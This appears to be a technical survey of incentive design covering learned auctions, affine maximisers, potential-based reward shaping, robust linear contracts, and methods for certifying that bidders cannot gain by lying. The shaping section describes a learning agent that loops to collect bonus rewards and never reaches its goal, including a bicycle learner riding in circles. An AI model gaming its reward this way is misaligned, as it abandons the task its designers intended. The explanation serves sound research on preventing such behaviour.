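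The same approach works without money. *MenuNet* (2026) assigns students to schools by giving each student a personal menu of admission probabilities, which a network computes from the other students' preferences. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* also repairs a network after training, but it adjusts who wins instead of the prices, so that a bidder never loses the item by raising a bid.

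Menus no longer guarantee strategyproofness when a bidder's own report indirectly affects its menu. Suppose a seller retrains the network every week on the previous week's bids. Each weekly auction is strategyproof on its own, but a bidder that returns every week can bid low now to get lower prices later.

### Affine maximisers

An affine maximiser avoids conflicts between bidders by choosing one allocation for everybody. The designer fixes a list of allocations in advance, along with a positive weight wᵢ for each bidder i and a boost λₖ for each allocation k. If vᵢ(k) is the value that bidder i reports for allocation k, the rule

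chooses k to maximise w₁v₁(k) + … + wₙvₙ(k) + λₖ.

Call this sum the score of k, and call the score without bidder i's term the others' score. Write k* for the winning allocation. Bidder i then pays

pᵢ = (highest others' score of any k − others' score of k*) / wᵢ.

A bidder's payoff is its true value for k* minus this payment. This equals the score of k*, calculated with the bidder's true value, minus the highest others' score, all divided by wᵢ. The highest others' score does not depend on the bidder's own bid, so the bidder can affect its payoff only through the score of k*. An honest bid makes the rule choose the allocation with the highest true score, which maximizes the bidder's payoff.

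If all weights are 1 and all boosts are 0, this is the rule of Clarke and Groves, and for a single item it is the second-price auction. A boost of 0.5 to the allocation in which the seller keeps the item acts as a reserve price. With bids of 0.8 and 0.3, the first bidder still wins but pays 0.5 instead of 0.3. When both values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this boost raises the seller's average revenue from 0.333 to 0.417.

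In *Differentiable Economics for Randomized Affine Maximizer Auctions*, Curry, Sandholm and Dickerson (2022) used gradient descent to choose the allocations too, including lotteries over items. They started with 2,048 or 4,096 allocations, but one trained auction used only ten of them on the sampled bids. A person can read a list of ten allocations and their boosts, whereas it is hard to follow how a network like RegretNet maps bids to outcomes.

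In some settings, restricting the search to affine maximisers excludes no strategyproof way of choosing outcomes. *Socially efficient mechanism on the minimum budget* (2024) states a theorem that Kevin Roberts proved in 1979: if there are at least three outcomes and agents may place any value on any outcome, every strategyproof rule chooses its outcomes as an affine maximiser does. Curry and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't cover ordinary auctions, in which a bidder cares only about what it receives and never minds receiving more. Better strategyproof rules can therefore exist in these auctions, and GemNet finds some. The table gives average revenue in the experiments of Wang and colleagues, where values are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and each bidder's values add up across items. AMenuNet is a network that learns affine maximisers.

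| Rule | Strategyproof by design | 2 bidders, 5 items | 3 bidders, 3 items | 3 bidders, 5 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best separate auction for each item | Yes | 2.08 | 1.59 | 2.66 |
| AMenuNet | Yes | 2.28 | 1.63 | 2.80 |
| GemNet | Yes | 2.31 | 1.67 | 3.12 |
| RegretNet or a later variant | No | 2.44 | 1.68 | 2.65 |

GemNet beat the affine maximiser by 1.5%, 2.6% and 11.5% using the published margin. Three or more items require a wider margin, which could lower these figures.

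The loss can be much larger when bidders' values are correlated. Sun, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Affine Maximizer Auctions with Correlation-Aware Payment*, give an example in which two bidders' values for one item always add up to 1. Each bid then reveals the other bidder's value, so the seller can give each bidder a personal reserve price of 1 minus the rival's bid. If the values are 0.8 and 0.2, the first bidder wins and pays 0.8, its full value. The seller earns 0.75 on average, compared with 0.5 from a second-price auction with a fixed reserve of 0.5. No affine maximiser can use this pricing rule, because it charges the winner less when the rival bids more, and an affine maximiser's payments never fall when a rival's bid rises. Sun and colleagues prove that for other distributions, the best deterministic affine maximiser can earn an arbitrarily small fraction of the best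 possible revenue.

One proposal raises revenue by adding to each bidder's payment a charge that depends only on the other bids. The bidder cannot influence the charge, so honest bidding stays optimal. But the design no longer automatically guarantees voluntary participation, because a bidder might pay more than the item is worth to it. Training penalises such losses without fully preventing them, although a further adjustment after training can rule them out.

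The proof requires the weights, boosts and list of allocations to stay the same whatever the bidders report. *Automated Design of Affine Maximizer Mechanisms in Dynamic Settings* (2024) extends the family to planning problems, in which agents report their reward functions and the rule chooses a course of action over many steps. It relies on the same condition. The rule must also find the true maximum over its list. Three bidders and 20 items give about a trillion possible allocations, too many to compare in each auction. Shortening the list in advance keeps the guarantee, but running a heuristic search over the full list may lose it, because a bidder could misreport to steer the heuristic towards an allocation the bidder prefers.

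### Potential-based shaping

Agents that learn by trial and error often need extra rewards along the way, because the reward for finishing the task comes too rarely to learn from. But an agent may pursue these extra rewards instead of finishing the task. Suppose a robot earns 10 for reaching a goal, which ends the task, and the designer adds a bonus of 2 for each arrival at a checkpoint one step before the goal. The robot discounts rewards by a factor of 0.95 per step. From the checkpoint, stepping to the goal earns 10. Walking a three-step loop back to the checkpoint earns 2 per lap, which is worth 12.7 if the robot repeats it forever, so the best policy under this reward never reaches the goal. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) recounts a real case in which a learner that was supposed to ride a bicycle to a goal rode in circles instead.

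Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that potential-based shaping rules this out. For any function Φ of the state, called the potential, the designer pays the agent

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the agent's discount factor. Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

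The sum telescopes because each intermediate term, such as γΦ(s₁) or γ²Φ(s₂), appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. After T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows, leaving −Φ(s₀). This total depends only on where the agent starts, so the bonuses change every policy's return by the same amount and don't change the ranking of policies. If the task can end, the designer has to give every end state a potential of zero, because otherwise the leftover γᵀΦ(s_T) would favour some endings over others.

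In the robot example, let the checkpoint have a potential of 2 and every other state 0. Arriving at the checkpoint now pays 1.9, and leaving it costs 2. From the checkpoint, going to the goal is worth 10 − 2 = 8, and circling forever is worth −2. The gap between them is 10, just as it would be without any bonus. Without discounting, a lap through any three states A, B and C pays

[Φ(B) − Φ(A)] + [Φ(C) − Φ(B)] + [Φ(A) − Φ(C)] = 0.

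Ng and colleagues also proved that, if the designer knows nothing further about the environment, only this form of bonus is certain to preserve the optimal policies. Any other form makes a wrong policy optimal in some environment.

*Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) extended the guarantee to several agents. If all agents but one keep their policies fixed, the telescoping sum means that shaping changes the remaining agent's return by the same constant whichever policy it follows, so its gain from any deviation stays the same. A combination of policies is therefore an equilibrium with the bonuses if and only if it is one without them, even if each agent has its own potential. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) proves the converse for games, which is that any other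 form of bonus changes the equilibria of some game.

Under this theorem, bad equilibria remain equilibria, just as good ones do. Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated this with a game for two learning agents. The first agent can take a safe exit, which gives a reward of 9, or move to a state in which both agents choose between two actions. The reward there is 10 if their choices match and -10 if they don't. Matching is an equilibrium. Taking the safe exit is also an equilibrium if the second agent would pick its more likely action at most 95% of the time, because the first agent then can't expect more than 9 from trying to match it.

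Without shaping, the agents learned to match in 72% of cases. With potentials that rose along the path to a match, they always learned to match. When the highest potential was on the mismatch, they settled on the safe exit and never learned to match, although the equilibria were the same in all three versions. A fourth group received ordinary bonuses, including 30 for a mismatch, and learned to mismatch, which is not an equilibrium of the original game.

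The potential can determine which equilibrium the agents learn because it changes what they try first. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several standard learning algorithms, these bonuses have the same effect as adding each state's potential to the agent's initial estimate of that state's value. A single learner that explores enough will eventually correct a bad estimate, but when several agents learn together, one agent's early mistake changes what the others experience, and the group may settle permanently on a different equilibrium.

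A designer can therefore let a model suggest the potential without having to trust its judgement. In *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a model that compares images with text supplies the potential. *MARS-RA* (2026) uses a potential to pass on scores of each agent's contribution to its team. A poor potential can slow the agents' learning or lead them to a worse equilibrium of the original game, but it can't create a new one. Potentials also can't repair a faulty original reward, because they preserve its equilibria.

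The guarantee also requires the bonus and the learner to use the same discount factor. Otherwise, the terms don't cancel. *SAT-MARL* (2020) used 1 in the bonus and 0.95 in most of its learners, which leaves the agent with a reward of 5% of a state's potential for each step it spends there. An agent can therefore gain reward by staying where the potential is high, though the paper reported that the mismatch made little difference in its tests.

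The scores in *MARS-RA* change during training, whereas the early proofs assumed a fixed potential. Devlin and Kudenko's *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* extended the guarantee to potentials that change over time. The bonus must then use each state's potential at the time the agent is in that state, or the sum no longer telescopes. For some useful bonuses that are hard to write as a potential, *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes a method that shrinks the bonus to zero during training, so that the agent finishes learning on the original reward alone.

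### Linear contracts

Menus, affine maximisers and shaping all assume that the designer knows what the agents can report or do. *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) drops that assumption in a model where a principal hires an agent, sees the output but not the action that produced it, and can never pay the agent less than zero. The principal knows some of the agent's possible actions and judges each contract by its worst result across whatever other actions the agent might have.

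Suppose a linear contract gives the agent a share α of the output, and the principal knows of one action, which produces an output of 100 and costs the agent 16. With that action the agent would net 100α − 16. If it chooses some other action, that action must net it at least as much, so its pay must be at least 100α − 16. Pay is α times output, so the output must average at least 100 − 16/α. The principal keeps the rest, and its profit is at least

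(1 − α)(100 − 16/α) = 116 − 100α − 16/α.

The guaranteed profit is highest when 100 = 16/α², which gives α = 0.4 and a profit of 116 − 40 − 40 = 36. In general, for a known action with output y and cost c, the best share is √(c/y) and the guarantee is (√y − √c)². Shares of 0.2 and 0.8 would each guarantee only 16, the first because the agent would have little to lose by switching to a less productive action, and the second because the principal would give away too much.

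The guarantee costs the principal money if the agent turns out to have no other actions. The principal then earns 60 from the known action under the linear contract, but could have paid just 16 and kept 84 if sure of the agent's options. The gap can widen with more known actions. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* reports that the worst-case shortfall of linear contracts grows in proportion to the number of actions.

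A contract with a threshold can expose the principal to a risk that the linear contract avoids. Suppose the principal pays a bonus of 40 for any output of 50 or more. The known action still earns the agent 40. But the agent may have a free action that produces 50 with probability 0.61 and nothing otherwise. That action pays the agent 24.4 on average, slightly more than the 24 it would net from the known action, and leaves the principal with 6.1. Under the linear contract, the free action would pay the agent only 12.2, so the agent would reject it.

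Carroll proves that no single contract guarantees the principal more than the best linear one. In the proof, all the principal knows about the agent's behaviour is the lowest payoff the agent will accept. To turn that into a lower limit on its own profit, the principal needs a straight-line relation between the two payoffs. Under any contract with a positive guarantee, profit is at least a constant plus a multiple of the agent's pay. The principal can replace that contract with one that makes the two sides equal. The new contract is a straight line that pays the agent at least as much at every output, and its guarantee is no lower. The principal can then drop any fixed payment, which doesn't affect the agent's choice, and pay only a share of output.

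Later work found that linear contracts are also the best choice when the principal lacks other kinds of information. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) describes a version in which the principal knows every action's cost and average output, but not how the output varies around that average. *Robust Contracts with Exploration* (Liu, 2022) shows that linear contracts remain optimal for a principal who hires one agent after another and learns from what each one does. For teams, *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Zuo, 2026) proves that if any member's pay is not linear in the output, the only equilibrium that holds under every possible pattern of output is one in which nobody makes an effort. A principal who picks the contract at random can do better than with any single contract, sometimes by an arbitrarily large factor, but *Randomization and the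 Robustness of Linear Contracts* shows that the contracts in the lottery should still be linear.

These guarantees can fail when the agent benefits privately from an action. Suppose an unknown action could bring the agent a benefit worth 9 on top of its pay. The known action's cost in the calculation above then effectively rises from 16 to 25, so the best share rises to 0.5 and the guarantee falls to 25. If the private benefit could reach 84, no contract would guarantee any profit. Carroll warns that the model does not suit situations where the agent might steal all the output.

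Harm to the principal is a worse problem. The proof assumes that output is never negative. Suppose the agent has a free gamble that produces 130 half the time and destroys 1,000 the other half. Under the 40% contract, the agent earns 52 when the gamble succeeds and nothing when it fails, since its pay cannot go below zero. This averages 26, more than the 24 it earns from the known action, so it gambles, and the principal loses 461 on average.

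Carroll's result still applies if the principal knows how bad the worst output can be, because it can pay the agent a share of output above that minimum. If the minimum is −1,000, the best contract pays about 12% of the sum of output and 1,000. The agent then gets about 133 for the known action, which produces only 100. The principal can guarantee only that it loses no more than 149, so it would do better to hire nobody. AISI frames the open problem of severely harmful actions as a trade-off, in which measures that make harm less likely also make the agent less useful.

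## Measuring and certifying what an agent gains by deviating

A designer who wants a rule from outside these families has to find out how much agents could gain by deviating under it. RegretNet is the standard example, because nothing in its structure prevents profitable lies. An attack searches for such lies and gives only a lower bound on the gain. Statistical methods give an upper bound that holds with high probability, under assumptions about the agents. A certificate is a proved upper bound, which a solver can compute for some small neural networks.

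### Searching for profitable lies

RegretNet's training includes an attack that searches for profitable lies. For each sampled combination of values and each bidder, the training program keeps one candidate lie. It calculates how a small change in the lie would affect the bidder's payoff, then adjusts the lie in the direction that raises the payoff. Dütting and colleagues repeat this step, called gradient ascent, 25 times before each update of the network. They save the resulting lie and start from it the next time the same values come up.

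Let rᵢ be the average amount that bidder i gains from the lies found in the current batch of samples. The program adjusts the network to reduce

loss = −(average revenue) + Σᵢ λᵢrᵢ + (ρ/2)(Σᵢ rᵢ)².

The weights λᵢ and ρ determine how heavily the loss penalises gains from lying. *Auction learning as a two-player game* (2020) describes a training loop that updates the attack first and then the network. At longer intervals, the program raises ρ by a fixed amount and each λᵢ by ρrᵢ, so the penalty for a persistent gain keeps growing. In practice, training first raises revenue and then reduces the gains from lying.

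Dütting and colleagues tested the finished auctions with a stronger attack, which ran for 2,000 steps from each of 1,000 random starting lies. In their two-item auctions, the average gain from lying was below 0.001.

Every profitable lie that an attack finds is real, but the attack can miss better ones. Suppose a bidder in a first-price auction values the item at 0.8 and the rival bids 0.5. The best lie is a bid just above 0.5, which gains almost 0.3. An attack that starts from a bid of 0.2 never moves, because the bidder still loses after any small change, so it finds no gain. RegretNet's outputs change smoothly, so its slopes are rarely exactly zero, but an attack can still get stuck in a nearly flat region or at a local maximum. *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* (Curry, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) cites research on inputs that fool image classifiers, where gradient attacks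 often fall short of the best attack and the result depends strongly on the optimizer.

Dütting and colleagues proved a bound on the gain for values outside the sample. With high probability, the true average gain exceeds the sample average by no more than a margin that shrinks as the sample grows and is larger for larger networks. But the bound assumes that the designer knows the best lie for every sampled combination of values, and Pieroth and Sandholm (2024) note in *Verifying Approximate Equilibrium in Auctions* that gradient ascent does not meet that assumption. The bound therefore accounts for sampling error, but not for gains missed because the search failed to find the best lie.

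### Bounds from samples and a grid

A designer who tries every lie on a grid can't get stuck at a local optimum, but may miss gains from lies between the grid points. Dütting and colleagues saw this when they compared RegretNet with the linear program of Conitzer and Sandholm. For two bidders and three items, they divided each value's range into five intervals, and the program took 69 hours to solve. To run the resulting rule on other values, they rounded each bid to the nearest grid point. Bidders could then gain 0.019 on average by lying, although the program's constraints had ruled out such gains on the grid.

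Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2019), in *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility*, proved a limit on how much a grid can miss. They measure the most that an agent of any type can gain, averaged over the other agents' types, when the others are honest. In the earlier first-price example, this is 0.25, the gain of a bidder with value 1. The designer needs only N samples from the distribution of types, not the distribution itself. For every pair of a true type and a false report on the grid, the method averages the gain over the samples, and it keeps the largest average. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

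true gain ≤ largest gain on the grid + 4Lw + 8k/N + 2√((2d/N) ln(eN/d)) + 2√(ln(2n/δ)/(2N)).

Here n is the number of agents, and every type lies within a distance w of some grid point. The first two error terms account for the error that can arise from checking only grid points. In these terms, L is the steepest slope of the payoff between jumps, and k is the largest number of samples whose payoffs jump within a distance w of the same point. The other two terms account for sampling error and depend on the pseudo-dimension d, which measures how varied the payoffs can be across samples. For a first-price auction of one item, d equals 2.

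An example from Balcan and colleagues shows why the jumps matter. A bidder with value 1 faces four sampled rival bids of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Its best false bids are just above 0.4 or 0.6, and they gain 0.3 on average. Searching a grid with steps of 0.25 finds an average gain of 0.25, which is close. Suppose instead that all four rival bids fall between 0.775 and 0.85. A bid just above 0.85 beats them all and gains 0.15, but the grid has no point between 0.75 and 1. At 0.75 the bidder always loses, and at 1 it wins but pays its full value, so the search finds no gain. Balcan and colleagues rule out such bunching by assuming that the density of the types has an upper limit.

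The bound needs very large samples to be tight. For a first-price auction of one item with two bidders, the two sampling terms add up to about 0.16 with 10,000 samples and 0.019 with a million, at 99% confidence. Bringing them below 0.001 would take about half a billion samples. The actual error is usually smaller, but the theorem does not guarantee this. The bound can therefore confirm that a rule is roughly truthful, but it is too coarse to confirm gains as small as those reported for RegretNet.

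The grid error also gets much larger when bidders can bid on bundles. In a first-price auction where n bidders can bid on every bundle of ℓ items, the error grows with (n + 1)^(2ℓ). For two bidders, this factor is 81 with two items and about 3.5 billion with ten.

The bound applies to agents of every type, including rare ones, but it limits only their average gain over the other agents' types. No sample is enough to bound the gain against the worst combination of the other agents' types, because that combination may never appear in the sample. The theorem assumes that types are independent and that the samples come from the population that will take part.

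Pieroth and Sandholm extended the method to agents who don't report truthfully, such as first-price bidders who each bid half their value. To check such a strategy, the designer samples the bids that the other agents submit under it. Then, for each type on the grid, the designer compares the strategy's bid with every bid on the grid.

The strategies must not be too steep or too flat. If bidders with very different values submit almost the same bid, the payoffs jump at almost the same point, and the grid may miss a gain. Bidding half one's value only doubles the density of the bids. But bidders who share a budget limit may all bid exactly that limit, and the theorem does not cover that case.

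Correlated types cause another difficulty because a bidder's own type carries information about its rivals. The designer would need a separate sample of rivals' bids for each type, but with continuous values the same type never comes up twice. Pieroth and Sandholm group similar types together and add an error term for how much the rivals' behaviour can vary within a group. That term is often hard to calculate. Their bound also averages over the bidder's own type, so a rare type might gain much more. Balcan and colleagues had also published a bound for correlated types, but withdrew it after Pieroth and Sandholm pointed out that it overlooked strategies in which the bid depends on the bidder's type.

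### Certificates from integer programming

Curry and colleagues replace the attack with an exact search. They fix every bidder's true values and use a solver to find the bid that gives one bidder the highest payoff. The bidder's exact gain for those values is this payoff minus the payoff from bidding honestly.

This works because their version of RegretNet consists mostly of ReLUs, units that output their input z if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose the designer knows that z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. With a switch s that must be 0 or 1, the following conditions describe the output x exactly:

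x ≥ 0, x ≥ z, x ≤ us, x ≤ z − l(1 − s).

The second and fourth conditions force x = z when s = 1, and the first and third force x = 0 when s = 0. Writing these conditions for every unit turns the network into a mixed-integer program, which has linear conditions and some variables restricted to whole numbers.

The solver starts by letting each switch take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem an easy linear program but allows impossible outputs. With l = −2 and u = 3, for example, an input of 0 could produce an output as high as 1.2. The best payoff in this easier problem is an upper limit on what any lie can gain, though it may be too high. The solver then lowers the limit by setting one switch after another to 0 or 1, and it discards any case that can't beat the best lie found so far. Once the upper limit equals the payoff from that lie, the solver has proved that no better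 lie exists.

Curry and colleagues had to change RegretNet to make this possible. The original turns scores into probabilities with softmax, which has no exact linear form, so they replaced it with a piecewise linear function called sparsemax. RegretNet also charges each bidder a fraction of what its bid says its allocation is worth, so that no honest bidder pays more than that worth. The fraction and the stated worth both change with the bid, so calculating the payment means multiplying two variables, which makes the program harder to solve. Curry and colleagues kept this design in some networks, but in others they let the network set payments directly and penalised overcharging during training. In those networks, about 5% of honest bidders paid too much, by at most 0.008.

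Curry and colleagues also tried a training penalty (regularisation) that favours units whose input always has the same sign, because these units need no switch. The table gives averages over random combinations of values, and the two-bidder figures are for the first bidder.

| Auction | Limit on payments | Regularisation | Gain found by attack | Certified gain | Seconds per certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
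| 1 bidder, 2 items | Built in | No | 0.014 | 0.019 | 25.6 |
| 1 bidder, 2 items | Built in | Yes | 0.003 | 0.004 | 7.2 |
| 1 bidder, 2 items | Trained | Yes | 0.009 | 0.011 | 0.03 |
| 2 bidders, 2 items | Built in | No | 0.009 | 0.014 | 13.9 |
| 2 bidders, 2 items | Built in | Yes | 0.008 | 0.013 | 5.8 |
| 2 bidders, 2 items | Trained | Yes | 0.006 | 0.011 | 5.5 |

These were the first certificates for learned auctions. They showed that the attack typically found only about 60% to 80% of the true gain, and just 53% in the last row. Curry and colleagues attacked 3,000 combinations of values and certified a different 1,000, but chance can't explain the gap. In the two-bidder case with a built-in limit and regularisation, the difference of 0.005 is about ten times its standard error.

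The average gains are small compared with the highest possible payoff of 2, but a few combinations of values allowed gains near 0.1. The networks were less truthful than the original RegretNet, for which a similar attack had found average gains below 0.001. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much that attack missed on the original RegretNet.

Solving took longer with more items, averaging 160 seconds for two bidders and three items but 5 seconds for three bidders and two items. Each program varies only one bidder's bid, so an extra item adds a dimension to the search but an extra bidder does not.

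Each certificate covers every lie that one bidder could tell, but for only one combination of true values. To bound the bidder's average gain over all combinations, the designer has to combine certificates with a statistical bound. If gains lie between 0 and 2, Hoeffding's inequality implies with 99% confidence that the true average is at most about 0.1 above the average of 1,000 certificates for randomly drawn values. A million certificates would cut this margin to 0.003, but at 5.8 seconds each they would take a single machine 67 days per bidder. The margin holds only if the designer did not use the same values to choose the network.

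### Verifying every possible bid

Extending such a program to all true values at once would be harder, because the bidder's payoff would then include the product of two unknowns, its value and its chance of winning. When only one item is for sale, the designer can avoid this by checking only who wins. Guo, Liu and Conitzer do this for deterministic auctions with correlated bidders in *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation*. Because the best auction of this kind is hard to find, they aim for one that is provably strategyproof and earns close to an upper bound on revenue.

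They rely on Myerson's result that a single-item auction can be strategyproof if and only if its allocation is monotone, meaning that a winner who raises its bid still wins if the other bids stay the same. Each bidder then has a threshold, set by the rival bids, above which it wins. The auction charges the winner that threshold, so honest bidding is best for the same reason as in a second-price auction.

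If an allocation rule isn't monotone, no payment rule can make honest bidding optimal. Suppose a bidder would win by bidding 0.5 but lose by bidding 0.7. A bidder who values the item at 0.5 would stay away if charged more than that, so the price for a bid of 0.5 can be at most 0.5. A bidder who values the item at 0.7 then gets nothing by bidding honestly but could gain at least 0.2 by bidding 0.5.

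The designer can therefore verify the allocation alone and calculate the payments afterwards. Once the allocation is known to be monotone, a computer can find the threshold by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. Twenty halvings shrink the interval to about a millionth of its original width.

#### Training and checking the network

The network learns from a greedy allocation, which gives the item to the bidder with the highest *marginal profit*. This is the revenue the seller can expect to gain, given the other bids, from letting a bidder win at its current bid. If a bidder's value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the marginal profit of a bid x is 2x − 1, or 0 if x is below 0.5. The greedy allocation's expected revenue is an upper bound on what any auction of the required kind can earn. For two bidders with independent values from this distribution, the bound is 0.417,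 which a second-price auction with a reserve of 0.5 achieves. When bidders' values are correlated, the greedy allocation is rarely monotone, so the seller usually can't use it directly.

Guo and colleagues train a network with two hidden layers of 20 ReLUs to imitate the greedy allocation. A network this small can't reproduce fine detail, and it often smooths out the places where the greedy allocation is not monotone.

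The check uses mixed-integer programs that each contain two copies of the network. In the first copy, bidder i bids b and wins. In the second, it bids b′ ≥ b and loses to a particular alternative, either a rival or the option of not selling. All other bids are the same in both copies, and the solver chooses every bid to maximize b′ − b. If the maximum is 0, or no such bids exist, raising a winning bid never makes bidder i lose to that alternative. With n bidders there are n² programs, which together cover the whole continuous range of bids, whereas GemNet needs a grid and a safety margin.

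If the allocation is not monotone, the solver returns bids that show the failure. Guo and colleagues usually train again from a new random start. They can also continue training with these counterexamples, adding a penalty whenever the higher bid gives the bidder a smaller share of the item than the lower one. During training the network divides the item into shares, but the finished auction gives the whole item to the bidder with the largest share.

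If neither works, they repair the allocation when the auction runs. Suppose that under the network's allocation, a bidder wins with bids between 0.5 and 0.6, loses between 0.6 and 0.75, and wins again above 0.75. With the other bids fixed, another set of integer programs finds the bidder's highest losing bid, 0.75. The auction then charges at least 0.75, and if the bidder bid less, nobody gets the item. This makes every network's allocation monotone, but it loses some sales.

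A final step raises the winner's price further if a higher price would earn more on average under the distribution. This can't make lying profitable, because the new price also depends only on the other bids.

#### Revenue and limits

Guo and colleagues tested their method on 65 correlated distributions. The table shows how far average revenue fell short of the upper bound. The RegretNet variant uses their verification and discards its payment network after training, so it is also strategyproof.

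| Distributions | Verified small network | Verified RegretNet variant | Second-price with best reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bidders, 17 distributions | 0.26% | 2.7% | 4.2% |
| 3 bidders, 10 distributions | 0.36% | 3.6% | 3.9% |
| 5 bidders, 10 distributions | 0.87% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| 2 bidders, 3 real datasets | 2.0% | Not reported | 22% |

Perhaps no strategyproof auction can reach the upper bound, so the true shortfall could be smaller still. The comparison with RegretNet is not quite even, because the small network's training uses the full distribution, whereas RegretNet needs only samples. Guo and colleagues also trained both for the same number of steps, although RegretNet trains two larger networks.

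The real datasets contain bids from eBay, from auctions for the right to build blocks on the Ethereum blockchain, and from a US electricity market. The rule's largest shortfall was 5.3%, on the electricity data, where the second-price auction fell short by 37%. The eBay distribution comes from only 13 auctions in which the same two people bid, so it is weak evidence of what the rule would earn in future auctions. The guarantee that nobody gains by lying does not depend on the distribution.

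Retraining was enough for all but two of the distributions. For two bidders, the first attempt always passed the check, and for three to five bidders, at least six of ten attempts did. Guo and colleagues constructed the two exceptions by using an integer program to search for distributions on which the greedy allocation greatly overstates the achievable revenue. On one of them, the best network that passed in 100 training runs without counterexample training or repair earned 0.452. Using both raised this to 0.463, against an upper bound of 0.468.

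The check limits how large the network can be. Each ReLU appears in both copies of the network and may need a switch in each, so 40 units can require 80 switches. In the worst case, each additional switch doubles the number of cases the solver must consider. The RegretNet variant has two hidden layers of 50 units in its allocation network, and verifying it for five bidders took 21 to 100 minutes. Repair is also slow to evaluate because it requires solving several integer programs for each set of bids.

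The method also works for several identical items if each bidder wants only one. With two items, revenue fell short of the upper bound by 0.67% on average, compared with 5.1% for the standard auction with a reserve price. But when items differ, a bid is a list of values, so checking what happens as one number rises is not enough.

Guo and colleagues suggest that a designer could check rules written as program code in a similar way, by training a small network to imitate the program and verifying the network. The proof would apply only to the network. In their experiments, the network was usually monotone even though the greedy allocation was not, so a designer who verifies the network has to run it in place of the program.

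## Proving properties of rules written as code

A program can describe an incentive rule far more briefly than a table. A second-price auction takes only a few lines of code, which work for any number of bidders and any bids, so a single proof about the code can cover every case. Each integer-programming certificate for a neural auction, by contrast, covers one combination of true values.

No procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program is strategyproof. Suppose an agent's type is a whole number, and the rule runs some other program for the number of steps the agent reports, then pays the agent 1 if that program has stopped. If the other program never stops, the rule never pays anyone, so an agent gains nothing by lying. If it stops after a million steps, an agent whose true number is 5 gains by reporting a million. Deciding whether the rule is strategyproof therefore means deciding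 whether the other program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs.

One way to make verification easier is to restrict how designers may write the rule. In *Verifiably Truthful Mechanisms* (2014), Brânzei and Procaccia study rules written as decision trees that choose where on a line to build a facility. Linear programming can efficiently check whether such a tree is truthful. Another way is to require a proof along with the program. In *Computer-aided Verification in Mechanism Design* (2015), Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues point out that although finding the proof may be hard, the designer has to do it only once. Every agent can then run a proof checker without understanding the proof.

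### Proof assistants

A proof assistant is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules of logic. Kerber, Lange and Rowat (2016), in *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning*, use one called Isabelle to prove that the second-price auction is strategyproof for any group of two or more bidders with non-negative values. Let b be any list of bids, and let b* be the same list with bidder i's bid replaced by its true value vᵢ. If uᵢ is bidder i's payoff, the theorem states that

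uᵢ(b*) ≥ uᵢ(b), for every bidder i and every list b.

Because b can contain any bids, this covers every lie by bidder i and everything the others might do. For the proof, let M be the highest bid among the others. There are four cases:

1. The honest bid wins, and so would the other bid. Both pay M, so the payoffs are equal.
2. The honest bid wins, but the other bid would lose. Honesty earns vᵢ − M, which is at least 0, and the other bid earns 0.
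3. The honest bid loses, but the other bid would win. Honesty earns 0. The other bid earns vᵢ − M, which is at most 0, because the honest bid would have won if vᵢ had been above M.
4. Both bids lose and earn 0.

A standard proof by Eric Maskin takes one paragraph. It works through bids below the true value and covers bids above it with the words "by symmetric argument". Isabelle doesn't accept such a step, so Kerber and colleagues had to spell out every case. Their main file has 185 lines, or 404 with the supporting files.

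The formal theorem treats an auction as a relation between bids and outcomes, and its inequality compares only outcomes that exist. If a faulty rule returned no outcome for some bids, the inequality would hold for those bids by default. A designer therefore also needs a proof that the rule always returns an outcome. Caminati, Kerber, Lange and Rowat proved this for a Vickrey auction in which bidders can bid on bundles of items. They also proved that the auction allocates only the available goods and never charges a negative price. *Proving soundness of combinatorial Vickrey auctions and generating verified executable code* (2013) describes how they also produced a program that can run the auction. They wrote the auction once in textbook form and once as an algorithm, proved in Isabelle that the two agree, and used Isabelle to generate the program from the algorithm.

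Barthe and colleagues note that this work does not cover incentives. An auction that charged winners their own bids would also allocate only available goods, charge non-negative prices and return one outcome for each set of bids. A seller could truthfully advertise such an auction as formally verified even though bidders would gain by lying about how much they value the goods.

Someone also has to read the formal statement and judge whether it is the right one, so its notation matters. Lange, Caminati and colleagues (2013) compared four systems on the second-price theorem in *A Qualitative Comparison of the Suitability of Four Theorem Provers*. Isabelle did well overall, but its notation was not the closest to a textbook's, and its automatically generated proofs were not the most readable.

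### Comparing two runs of the same program

A proof at Isabelle's level of detail takes a lot of work. Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues (2014), in *Higher-Order Approximate Relational Refinement Types for Mechanism Design and Differential Privacy*, introduced a programming language, HOARe², that automates much of it. The programmer writes code that computes one agent's payoff and adds assertions about two runs of that code:

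type₁ = type₂ (the agent's true type is the same in both runs);

report₁ = type₁ (the agent is honest in the first run);

payoff₁ ≥ payoff₂ (the first run pays at least as much).

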